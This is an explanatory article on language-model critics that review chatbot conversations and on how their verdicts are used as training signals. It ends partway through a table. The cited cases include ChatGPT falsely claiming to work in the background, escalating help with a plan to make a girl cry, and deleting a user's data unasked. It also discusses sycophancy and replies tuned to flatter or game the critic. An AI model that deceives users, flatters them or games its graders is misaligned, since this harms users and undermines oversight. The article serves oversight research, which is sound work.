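# AI critics that review chatbot conversations: training signal, blind spots and checks against human annotators

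## What a conversation critic is and why developers use one

A conversation critic is a language model that reads a stored conversation between a person and a chatbot and judges the chatbot's replies. Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, use critics to find faults in their chatbots, estimate how common each fault is, and train later versions to avoid it.

In an invented example, a man with a parking fine asks a chatbot how long he has to appeal. The chatbot answers that he has 30 days, so there is no hurry. He replies that the letter seems to give 14. The chatbot says the 14 days must be the period for paying at a discount and that he still has 30 days to appeal. Two weeks later, he returns to the conversation to say that he phoned the city and learned that the limit was 14 days and ran out yesterday.

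The developer has given the critic three criteria:

1. The chatbot asks for missing details when the right answer depends on them.
2. The chatbot admits uncertainty about facts that it cannot check.
3. When the user brings contrary evidence, the chatbot weighs it before repeating a claim.

The critic receives the whole conversation together with these lines and returns something like this:

> The conversation fails criteria 1, 2 and 3, with a severity of 5 out of 7. The chatbot never asked which city had issued the fine, stated one deadline as certain, and responded to the user's letter with a guess about discounts. The user missed his appeal. A better second reply would have asked him to copy out the sentence about appeals.

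The *conversation history* is the stored text of every turn in the dialogue. A *production conversation* is one that a real user had with a released chatbot. The numbered lines form a *rubric*, the written criteria by which a critic or a person judges a reply. The critic returns a *verdict*, which here combines a label (fail), a score and a written critique. A critic that sees two candidate replies can instead return a preference for one of them.

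A critic's verdicts change the chatbot only when the developer computes something from them and uses the result to adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training sets. Anything developers use in this way is a *training signal*. Work on critics is part of a wider research programme called *scalable oversight*, which develops methods that let people supervise AI systems whose output is too plentiful or too difficult for them to judge unaided.

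The critic goes by several names. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, an account of such reviews at OpenAI, uses both "AI judges" and grading models. Others say grader or classifier. "Classifier" is the least specific of these terms, because researchers also use it for models that sort conversations without judging the replies. For example, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used classifiers to label 202,590 donated conversations by topic and purpose.

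### Filter, review and replay

A developer can have a model judge replies at different times, and the timing determines how much text the model receives and how the developer can use its judgments.

A filter works during the conversation, so it can stop a bad reply before the user acts on it or pass the conversation to a human reviewer. It has to finish in the time that a user is willing to wait. In the parking case, it would have only the question and the first reply. It would probably have let the reply through, because thirty days is a plausible period for an appeal and the man had not yet mentioned the letter.

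Conversation critics proper review a conversation after it ends. By then the history includes the phone call to the city, and since nobody is waiting, the developer can use a slower and more capable model. Sheahan's judges worked offline on old production conversations. The verdict comes too late to help the man with the fine, but later users can benefit from a retrained model or a clearer rule.

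Developers use replay in the weeks before a release. The developer takes the opening of an old conversation, up to the message about the letter, has the new model write the next reply, and gives that reply to a critic. This tests the unreleased model on questions that users really asked. The rest of the old conversation no longer fits, because the man's complaint was about the old chatbot's reply and nobody knows what he would have written to the new one.

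### Why people cannot do the reading

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* attributes the same number to Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer product, so it is the company's own count, and no outsider has audited it. Adults read English non-fiction silently at an estimated average of 238 words a minute, and most read between 175 and 300, according to Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2024), which combined 190 studies.

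If each weekly user has one conversation a week, and the questions and replies total 500 words, that makes 600 billion words a week. Reading them once at Brysbaert's average speed would take about 42 million hours, a full working week for a little over a million people, with no allowance for breaks or for writing down verdicts. One conversation a week is almost certainly too low an estimate. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* summarises a study by researchers at OpenAI, Harvard and Duke, who counted over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. ChatGPT then had about 700 million weekly users, so each sent roughly 25 messages a week on average.

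A sample is enough to study common faults. If one conversation in ten contains a fault, a person who reads a few hundred will have a fair idea of its frequency. Rare faults are harder to find by reading. On the same assumptions, one full-time reader gets through about 1,100 conversations a week, so they would find a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations about every nine weeks and need some 17 years to collect a hundred examples. The same fault would occur 120,000 times in a week of 1.2 billion conversations. A critic can search at that scale, which seems the best argument for having one, as long as its false alarms do not vastly outnumber the real cases.

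Scalable oversight addresses the difficulty of reviewing replies as well as their volume. A reviewer may have time to read a reply but lack the language or expertise to judge it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the examples of finding every bug in a codebase and every factual error in a long essay. The paper also describes the risk this creates in training. If people rating answers systematically miss certain errors, a model trained on their ratings may learn to produce answers that look good but contain those errors.

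Automated reading also helps protect privacy, up to a point. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations in which automated tools did the sorting and researchers read no user messages. A critic that looks for faults protects privacy less, because it has to show its evidence. Sheahan's judges, for example, quoted from the conversations they flagged. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all still allow people to review some chats, as Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* explains, and all four let users keep their conversations out of model training.

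The choice of conversations affects what a review can find. Sheahan used only conversations from users whose settings allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. This rule is sensible, but a fault that occurs mostly in the conversations of people who opt out, perhaps those with medical or legal worries, could go largely unnoticed.

### What the rest of the conversation adds

In the parking case, a critic that saw only the first reply would have to know the city's rules on appeals, while a critic with the full history needs only the man's last message. Sheahan describes a similar real case, in which a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data but didn't make clear whether to delete whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows and offered no backup. The user ran it and reported that all the data had gone. Sheahan notes that the fault would have been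 difficult to detect without that message.

Some faults appear only across several replies. ChatGPT told another user that it was working on a task in the background and gave delivery times. Hours later, after several complaints, it admitted that it could not do the work at all. A critic that saw only the promise would need information about what the product can do, but Sheahan's judge inferred from the contradiction that ChatGPT could not do the work. In a third conversation, ChatGPT ended its messages with the same offer of further help eight turns in a row instead of taking the obvious next step. One such offer would have been harmless, but by the end the user asked it to stop. Faults that build gradually can also be more serious. One user wanted to make a girl cry, and ChatGPT went along with a series of requests, each for a harsher tactic than the one before.

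The user's reaction is a clue, but the critic still has to decide whether the chatbot did anything wrong, because people also get annoyed at correct answers and at refusals they dislike. Sheahan therefore treats worsening sentiment as a way to choose which conversations to examine, and says it is not a target to optimise.

The opposite error, treating a lack of complaint as satisfaction, is harder to guard against. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 paid participants chat with one of 20 models and privately note their reasons for each message and their reactions to each reply. One participant, an anxious first-time traveller, thought the model's standard packing and planning checklist was generic, but didn't say so and only asked for a structured breakdown. Frontier models had difficulty inferring such thoughts from the conversation. A critic reads the same text, so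 it presumably misses many of these disappointments too.

Quite often there is no reaction to read. In WildChat, a large public collection of chats through a third-party service, more than 60% of the conversations consist of one question and one reply, by Jin and colleagues' count. Other samples look different:

| Sample | Exchanges per conversation (one message and its reply) |
| --- | --- |
| WildChat, 4.7 million conversations | 1.7 on average |
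| ChatGPT histories of 300 regular users | 6.0 on average |
| ChatGPT conversations in the ShareChat corpus | 7.5 on average, median 3 |

The first two rows come from *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), which recruited people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity and asked them to donate their complete histories. The third comes from *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), where the gap between mean and median suggests many short conversations and a few very long ones. None of these samples represents ChatGPT's users in general. Still, a developer who samples at random will probably get many histories in which the user asked something, got an answer and left. The critic has to judge those answers on their own merits.

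Long conversations are also expensive to process. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella limited the expense by giving their topic classifier only the first five exchanges of each conversation. That is probably enough to identify the topic, but a critic given only those exchanges would miss any fault that began later.

### Origins and written standards

The method goes back to two projects from 2022. In June, OpenAI presented models trained to critique summaries, including their own, and reported that human evaluators found more flaws when they had the critiques. People still made the final judgment. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave much of that judgment to a model as well. Their model criticised and revised its own answers, and in a second phase a model chose the better of two answers. People supplied written principles for judging harm but did not label individual outputs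 as harmful. Neither project reviewed the everyday conversations of a mass-market chatbot, and OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT until November 30.

Critics still judge by written principles. OpenAI uses the Model Spec, a public document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its chatbot Claude, which descends from the 2022 list. These documents cover far more than any one verdict needs, so a developer looking for a particular fault can turn the relevant clauses into a short rubric. The first two lines of the parking rubric resemble a Model Spec clause under which a model should consider uncertainty, state its assumptions and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. Sheahan cites that clause against the Excel macro, as a minor violation. The false promises of background work fall under honesty, and the eight repeated offers fall under a clause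 against redundant text, though Sheahan calls that case borderline.

Applying a standard also means deciding who is at fault. One user asked ChatGPT to polish a message begging another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT had earlier warned against asking for money, but it wrote the message anyway. Sheahan classes this mainly as human misuse, which falls under OpenAI's Usage Policies. Sheahan thinks the model probably did not violate the Model Spec, though that depends on whether the user had expressed an intent to deceive. In the conversation about making a girl cry, the critic's clue was the user's growing distress, but the clause ChatGPT broke exists to protect the girl.

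A reviewer can also find harm to a user where the standard gives little guidance. Sheahan considers this an advantage of starting from the user's reaction, because such cases can reveal gaps in the Model Spec. A critic that checks replies only against the existing clauses would approve these replies.

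## How a verdict on a past conversation becomes a training signal

To improve a chatbot using a critic's verdicts, a developer samples conversations, removes identifying data and has the critic apply a rubric. The developer then collects the verdicts, selects cases, builds training data from them, trains the model and measures the fault again. Each step affects what the model learns, even those that seem clerical.

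### From stored conversations to training data

The choice of conversations determines whose complaints the model learns from. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models only on WildChat conversations from users with enough history and meaningful feedback. Their GPT-4o classifier labelled 26.51% of WildChat's user messages as renewed attempts in which the user clarified the request or commented on the reply, and only 1.25% as praise or satisfaction. A model trained on user reactions therefore learns mostly from people who push back on a reply.

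Software that removes names, addresses and account numbers makes mistakes, so its output needs checking. A language model did some of this checking for the ShareChat corpus (*ShareChat*, 2025). Removing details can also destroy evidence the critic needs. If the man with the parking fine had named his city and the software had deleted the name, the critic would wrongly fault the chatbot for not asking where he lived. Replacing the name with a placeholder such as CITY avoids this.

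The critic then receives the rubric and the conversation in a prompt. A typical prompt for comparing two replies, from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), supplies the history and both candidates, asks the critic to consider accuracy, helpfulness, clarity and tone, and requests a sentence or two of reasoning followed by A, B or tie. The order matters because a model that gives its verdict first may then generate reasons to fit it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) lists this bias among the faults of such judges.

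Many verdicts are useless for training, so the developer has to choose which ones to use. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) has a model extract rules from what users wrote after a reply. The model is prompted to ignore small talk and new questions, to return an empty list if the user was satisfied and suggested nothing, and to phrase each rule as a positive instruction. From the parking case, the model might extract "Ask which city issued the fine before stating a deadline."

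After training, the developer measures the fault again on conversations that the model has not seen. If the critic that supplied the training signal also measures the fault, the result can improve even where the critic is wrong, so an independent measure is valuable. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare their models. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) used an automatic grader to help train a medication assistant on stored conversations, then tested the new model against the previous one on live users for four weeks.

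### Five routes into the model

The simplest method is to keep the replies that the critic rates highly and fine-tune the model on them. This raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive word of those replies. The developer can also sample several new replies to the same opening and keep the best. When the critic is only approximately right, this raises the expected quality without guaranteeing a correct reply, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out. Because only good replies are kept, the model would learn nothing from failures such as the parking conversation.

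A written critique can help turn a failed reply into training data. Bai and colleagues took a model's reply to a provocative prompt and had the model criticise it under one of 16 principles, picked at random, and then rewrite it. They repeated this until they had four revisions. For training, they left out the critiques and paired each revision with the original prompt, so that the new model would give the better reply immediately. They also included ordinary helpful replies to keep the model useful. In the parking case, the revision would be a second reply that asks the man to copy out the sentence about appeals. However, a revision can introduce new errors, and fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce those too.

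The original and the revision also form a *preference pair*, which can train the model to avoid replies like the original as well as to write ones like the revision. Jin, Xu and colleagues built such pairs by having a model rewrite a reply based on the user's next message. They discarded rewrites that scored lower than the original. Where the user had left no feedback, the researchers sampled 64 candidate replies and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring.

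Training on pairs usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that every reply has a hidden quality, the *reward*, and that the chance of one reply beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation up to the chatbot's reply, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two candidate replies, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward of reply $y$ in that conversation. The constant $e$, about 2.718, is the base of natural logarithms. The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. This probability is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if the reward of $y_1$ is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2.

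Developers used to fit a separate model of the reward to the pairs before they trained the chatbot. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip that step. They started from a chatbot trained to earn high rewards without straying far from its earlier self, and showed that the reward of a reply can be read off from how much more probable the reply has become, apart from a term that is the same for every reply to $x$. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which leaves a loss, a number that training makes as small as possible:

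$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

- $D$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.
- $y_w$ is the reply that won the comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost; $x$ is again the conversation so far.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training writes reply $y$ after $x$, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters.
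- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this training.
- $\rho(y)$ is the ratio of these two probabilities: how many times likelier reply $y$ has become since training began.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer sets. A higher value holds the model closer to the reference.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

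Before training, the model and the reference agree, so $\rho$ equals 1 for both replies and the loss for a pair is 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the question about the letter twice as likely and the guess about discounts half as likely, the loss falls to 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks contrary to their labels influence each update more. This speeds up learning when the labels are right, but Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, warn that it also gives extra weight to pairs with wrong labels.

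Reinforcement learning uses the score as a reward. The model writes new replies during training and becomes more likely to write replies like those that earned high rewards. A penalty for differing from the reference model keeps its replies within the range that the scorer can judge accurately. The critic can supply the reward directly, or the developer can train a separate reward model on the critic's preferences, as Bai and colleagues did. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to write a critique before giving its score. They kept only training examples where the scores attached to the critiques agreed with human preferences. Because the chatbot model keeps trying new replies, reinforcement learning is the method most likely to produce replies that the critic overrates.

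The remaining route starts from a pattern across conversations instead of a single conversation. If the critic keeps finding cases where a chatbot insists on a deadline that the user's own letter contradicts, the developer can have a model invent scenarios about visas, tenancies and warranties in which the same thing could go wrong, and train on those. Anthropic did this with relationship scenarios. Invented scenarios expose no private text and can supply thousands of examples of a rare fault. They also help where no suitable conversations exist. Jin, Xu and colleagues had no open collection of users correcting a chatbot's mathematics, so they took 10,000 wrong solutions and simulated the users' replies. The simulated users pointed to the faulty step without giving the answer, which is more precise feedback than real users usually give.

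### A new reply to an old conversation

When a developer trains a model on the opening of an old conversation, the model writes a new reply. As in a replay, the developer needs a fresh judgment of that reply, because the user's later messages responded to the old one.

Even the opening causes problems in longer conversations, because it contains an older model's replies, whereas the new model in use has to continue from its own. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) call this mismatch *covariate shift* in *Regressing the Relative Future* and link it to models that fail to ask for missing information or correct their own mistakes. A model trained only on other models' histories has had little practice in recovering from its own errors.

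*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how far the old and new models' results can differ. A small deviation in the first turn can affect every later turn, so the limit gives the first turn the most weight. If the new model deviates equally at each turn, the weights add up to 15 for a five-turn conversation and 55 for a ten-turn one, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the limit. This limit is a worst case, and the new model may also deviate because it is better.

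Wang and colleagues also tested a remedy, which is to let the model hold whole conversations with a simulated user:

| Training of a small model (Gemma-3-4B) | Maths tutoring, correct answers | Document editing, overlap with target text (BLEU) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On fixed histories | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| With an off-the-shelf simulated user | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| With a simulated user tuned on example dialogues | 91.5% | 34.6 |

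The untuned simulator hurt results on the editing task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simulated users accepting poor work too readily, which teaches the model to please them. The tuned simulator's lead over fixed histories in editing is smaller than the variation between runs, so the evidence for tuning comes mainly from mathematics. The paper describes the tuning as alignment with human behaviour, but the example dialogues came from a simulator run on a larger language model.

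As an easier alternative, Jin, Xu and colleagues kept the users' messages from WildChat and regenerated the chatbot's side with the model family they were training. This makes the histories more like the new model's own, but the users were still reacting to ChatGPT. The new model's own histories aren't always the best material either. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026), on training a weaker model with a stronger one as teacher, notes that the teacher's guidance can become unreliable when the weaker model has written all of the context. A critic may also become unreliable when it judges odd conversations.

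Hindsight can also make a verdict unfair. The critic has information about the 14-day limit that the chatbot lacked when it wrote its first reply. A fair verdict would fault the chatbot for sounding certain. The critic could reasonably use the later turns to find the fault, then check whether a reader could have seen that fault from the opening alone.

### Which turn was at fault

The critic gave the whole parking conversation a severity of 5 out of 7. Training has to apply that score to particular replies, and researchers call the problem of dividing it among them *credit assignment*. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model produce several conversations from the same start, compares each one's final score with the group's average, and applies the difference to every turn. If the chatbot had closed with a frank apology and a useful tip about late appeals,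 training would discourage those along with the bad advice. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) finds that final rewards can give too much credit to the last step and too little to important earlier ones.

Comparing more conversations has limited value because, as *RTPO* (2026) explains, two conversations that begin with the same question can be in different situations by the third turn. A good reply to an angry user may therefore score worse than a mediocre reply to a calm one. A fair comparison requires replies to the same history, but branching into two alternatives at each of ten turns would take 1,024 conversations. *MICA* (2026), on emotional-support dialogue, rejects full branching because of this exponential growth. Instead, it combines a reward for each turn with the results of the rest of the dialogue.

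*EIBench* (2026) gets its turn-by-turn rewards from a simulated user whose emotional state changes after each reply. The model is rewarded for turns that leave the user less upset or more willing to engage. That suits emotional support, but it would be a poor signal for the parking case, because the man needs to know he may have only 14 days, and telling him will probably upset him.

Gao and colleagues' solution seems the cleanest. They stop a conversation at one turn, have the model write two different replies, continue the conversation to the end from each, and compare the final scores. Because the two conversations are identical up to that turn, the difference in scores measures, on average, how much better one reply is than the other. A language model plays the user in the continuations, so the doubts about simulated users apply here too.

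With stored conversations, a developer can also ask the critic to identify which replies were faulty. In the parking example, the critic faulted the first reply for its certainty and the second for its guess about discounts. The developer can then build one preference pair for each of those replies and leave the other turns alone. This takes little effort, but it relies on the critic to find the right turn.

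### Random errors and one-sided errors

The pattern of a critic's mistakes matters more for training than their number. In 1,000 pairs where one reply really is better, a critic could be scored +1 each time it prefers the better reply and −1 each time it prefers the worse one. A perfect critic averages +1. A critic that errs at random on 20% of the pairs gets 800 right and 200 wrong, so it averages 0.6 (1 − 2 × 0.2). These random errors shrink the training signal to 60% of its full strength, but it still favors the better reply on average.

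Liang and colleagues prove that random errors have this effect on direct preference optimization. If an ideal judge would choose the better reply 90% of the time and 20% of the labels flip at random, the best-fitting model chooses it 74% of the time. The margin above 50% falls from 40 points to 24, which is again 60% of its original size.

More data can make up for random labeling errors. In *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan corrected the loss for a known share of flipped labels, $\varepsilon$, and derived a limit on the remaining error that grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. To reach the same limit as with correct labels, the developer needs about 2.8 times as many pairs when 20% of labels are flipped, and 25 times as many when 40% are. The proof covers a simplified class of models, but experiments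 also show a gradual decline. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 80.4% on a standard test when a quarter of its training labels were replaced with random ones, 75.7% when half were, and 53.2%, close to guessing, when all were.

Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely. Liang and colleagues cite studies that found error rates of 20 to 40% among both human and machine annotators. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 6.09% for UltraFeedback, a public dataset labeled by a language model, and 1.44% for a safety dataset. It also argues that errors cluster in complex or ambiguous cases, so assuming that they occur at random is optimistic.

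Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pairs come from users who show the chatbot their own work, such as a novel or a business plan. In each of these pairs, one reply flatters the user and the other, better reply gives honest criticism. A second critic judges the other 900 pairs perfectly but always prefers the flattering reply in these 100.

| Critic | Pairs judged correctly | Signal in the 900 other pairs | Signal in the 100 pairs about users' work |
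| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errs at random on 20% | 80% | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Always prefers flattery of users' work | 90% | +1 | −1 |

The flattering critic is more accurate overall, yet it trains the model to flatter everyone who shares their work. A million pairs in the same proportions would give the same −1, with less uncertainty. If the critic preferred flattery only 70% of the time, the signal would still be reversed, at −0.4.

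Repeating the verdict doesn't correct a critic's bias. If a critic is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five verdicts is right 94% of the time. But if it wrongly prefers flattery 70% of the time, a majority of five is right only 16% of the time, compared with 30% for a single verdict. Human raters can have this problem too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias that checking their agreement would not remove.

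Some one-sided errors do no harm on certain routes. If a critic gives every reply one point too many, its preferences between replies stay the same, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* found that a uniform shift in ratings did little damage. But on the route that keeps every reply above a fixed score, the extra point lets bad replies in. Leniency is also seldom uniform. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes how judges of computer code are lenient towards tidy code with clear comments. A model trained on such verdicts can raise its score by writing tidier code.

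Statistical corrections exist, but they need information from outside the labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates how likely each label is to be wrong and can reverse a label's effect on training when the estimate exceeds 50%. A correction that assumes one error rate for the whole dataset cannot do this. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) models the judge's deviation from human preferences separately and chooses the comparisons that reveal the most about those preferences, though it may choose the wrong ones if its model of that deviation is wrong. A critic that always favors flattery produces consistent labels, so somebody has to compare them with human reference labels for that class of conversations to distinguish its bias from a real preference.

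Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from preference training in practice. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a model drifts towards agreement when replies that agree with the user earn a higher reward on average than replies that don't. The paper found this drift in every configuration it tested and proposes a penalty for agreement to correct it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured three families of models at successive stages of training and found that the preference stage added little or no sycophancy. The base models were already quite sycophantic, and in one family the share of sycophantic responses to a user's challenge rose from 24.5% to 53.4% during supervised fine-tuning. Both papers could be right, since the drift depends on the labels and some datasets may contain little bias towards agreement. But the second result suggests that training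 on well-judged or revised replies, which also uses supervised fine-tuning, needs the same scrutiny as training on preference pairs.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

All of this assumes that a critic can recognise a bad reply even when a similar model wrote it. The usual argument is that a model writing a reply has to find one good text among a vast number of possible ones, while a judge only has to examine the text in front of it. For example, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take an enormous search, but anyone can check a proposed route quickly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes models that learned to recognise such routes accurately without being able to produce them.

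*The Future of Facts* (2026) compares the difference between producing a fact and checking one to the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. The critic has this advantage only if it has the knowledge in some form. A critic that shares the chatbot's false belief about appeal deadlines will accept "30 days" as correct. It regains the advantage when it has evidence that the chatbot lacked, such as a search tool, the city's website or the man's last message.

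Omissions are harder to judge than false statements. To notice that an answer about a medicine leaves out a dangerous interaction, the critic has to list the interactions itself as well as judge the answer. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) similarly distinguishes judging a given answer from listing all the acceptable ones. It also cites a contrary result from software testing, in which language models were better at writing checks for a program than at identifying which checks were correct.

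A critic may also detect flaws that it doesn't write down. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) compared how well models could tell flawed answers from sound ones with how well they could explain the flaws. It found no clear trend of the gap narrowing as models grew, and concluded that large models probably still had relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques. The gap may be different in newer models. Where it persists, a score could contain information that a training method based on written critiques would lose.

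Ethical questions often have no answer to check against. Suppose a user asks whether to stop speaking to his sister, and one reply supports him warmly while another asks what she would say about the quarrel. Choosing between them depends on how much weight to give loyalty and independence, and on facts about the sister that the critic doesn't have. The critic has to make much the same judgment as the chatbot, probably with much the same tendencies, and a reply that merely sounds balanced may pass. A rubric can make the task easier by listing things the critic can check, such as whether the reply stated the sister's motives as fact. But its writers then have to decide what counts as good advice, and a reply can meet all their criteria and still be bad advice.

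## Training experiments with critics and with user reactions

Controlled experiments can test whether critics help in practice. Researchers change one thing, such as whether a reviewer sees a model's critique or which reward a chatbot trains on, and keep everything else as similar as possible. The first experiments gave critiques to people checking a model's work. Later ones trained chatbots on a critic's preferences or on users' reactions, and several of those chatbots learned the wrong thing.

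### People reviewing with a critic's help

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues asked reviewers to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries that answered questions about a passage. For each question, the researchers' best model wrote one summary and a person wrote two, one honest and one with a deliberately hidden flaw. One reviewer checked each summary without help, and another checked it with eight critiques written by the model.

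| | Alone | With critiques |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model-written summaries in which the reviewer found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of the reviewers' criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The last two rows are the most convincing. A reviewer who sees eight suggestions might accept wrong ones, which would also raise the first number, so the people who had hidden the flaws judged the reviewers' criticisms. They accepted almost the same share with and without the critic. Even with help, though, reviewers missed more than half of the hidden flaws, and most of the additional flaws they found were minor. The critic had also learned from criticisms written by the same pool of reviewers, so it may have helped partly by reminding them to be thorough.

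OpenAI returned to the idea two years later with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviewed computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and record each one. The contractors were supposed to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning. Because the contractors had recorded each bug, raters could tell whether a critique had caught it.

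The study compared CriticGPT with ChatGPT prompted to write a critique, contractors working alone, and contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. Both models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did alone. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. The 63% figure is the better guide to ordinary use because most of CriticGPT's training data contained inserted bugs.

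Contractors who used the critic wrote reviews that were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone and about as comprehensive as the critic's own. Their reviews contained fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's, but more than those of contractors working alone. They often deleted the critic's comments and seldom added any, so they mostly helped by removing false alarms.

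CriticGPT's main tests used short pieces of code, each written in answer to one question. McAleese and colleagues did not test it on ethical judgments or long dialogues. They also ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. When it flagged a problem, a second contractor read the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. Because the 24% figure covers only answers the critic had flagged, the difference reflects both the critic's skill at choosing suspicious answers and the help its critiques gave the contractors.

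The experiment also did not test whether labels made with the critic's help produce a better chatbot. An ideal test would train one model on labels from contractors with the critic and another on labels from contractors without it, but the researchers considered this too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They acknowledged that a critic could introduce consistent biases into the labels, which more data would not fix.

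### Preferences from a model instead of a person

Bai and colleagues did train chatbots on the results. For their final version, a reward model learned harmlessness from 182,831 comparisons made by a language model and helpfulness from 135,296 comparisons made by people. They compared this chatbot with three others:

- one trained on human labels for helpfulness only
- one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness
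- one that had gone through only the first phase, in which it learned from revised replies.

Crowdworkers held conversations with the models and chose between two models' replies at each step. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. They judged the chatbot trained on a model's preferences the least harmful of the four kinds. The chatbot trained on revised replies alone was less harmful than the one trained only for helpfulness, but more harmful than the one trained on human harm labels.

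The comparison was somewhat unfair to the chatbot trained on human labels, because it was judged by a different standard from the one used in its training. The workers who supplied those labels chose the less harmful reply, which rewarded evasive answers such as a flat refusal to discuss a subject. A different group of workers judged the final test, and they were told to prefer a thoughtful explanation to an evasion. The experiment shows that a model's preferences can replace human harm labels and still produce a much less harmful chatbot. It does not show whether those preferences would beat new human labels collected under the new instructions.

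Two studies suggest that large models can revise well without written critiques. When Bai and colleagues had models revise their replies without criticising them first, small models did worse, but the largest showed no noticeable difference. Many of the large model's critiques were inaccurate or exaggerated, yet its revisions were usually less harmful than the originals. When Saunders and colleagues tested summaries, good critiques helped large models revise, but writing eight revisions without any critique and keeping the best one seemed to work at least as well. A developer who wants better training data might therefore do just as well to use the computing time to generate more candidates, although a critique also gives a person something to check.

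Too much training made the chatbot harsh with people who asked provocative questions, or made it attach the same comforting phrases to most of its replies. When asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, it ended its reply with "You are valid, valued, and cared for." The model that supplied the preferences had presumably chosen replies that used such phrases in moderation.

Researchers have since extended the approach from general principles to detailed criteria for each task, under the name *rubric-based reinforcement learning*.

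### Training on what users do

A developer could also learn from users' behaviour instead of using a critic. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2024) used 3.1 million messages that Meta's social chatbot BlenderBot had sent to real users. Pang, Roller and colleagues trained small models to predict how a user would react to a message. For each new reply, BlenderBot wrote 20 candidates and the system sent the one with the best predicted reaction. Five crowdworkers then compared each of these replies with the original chatbot's, and GPT-3.5 counted the controversial and unfriendly replies.

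| Predicted reaction that the system favoured | Wins minus losses against the original chatbot | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% |
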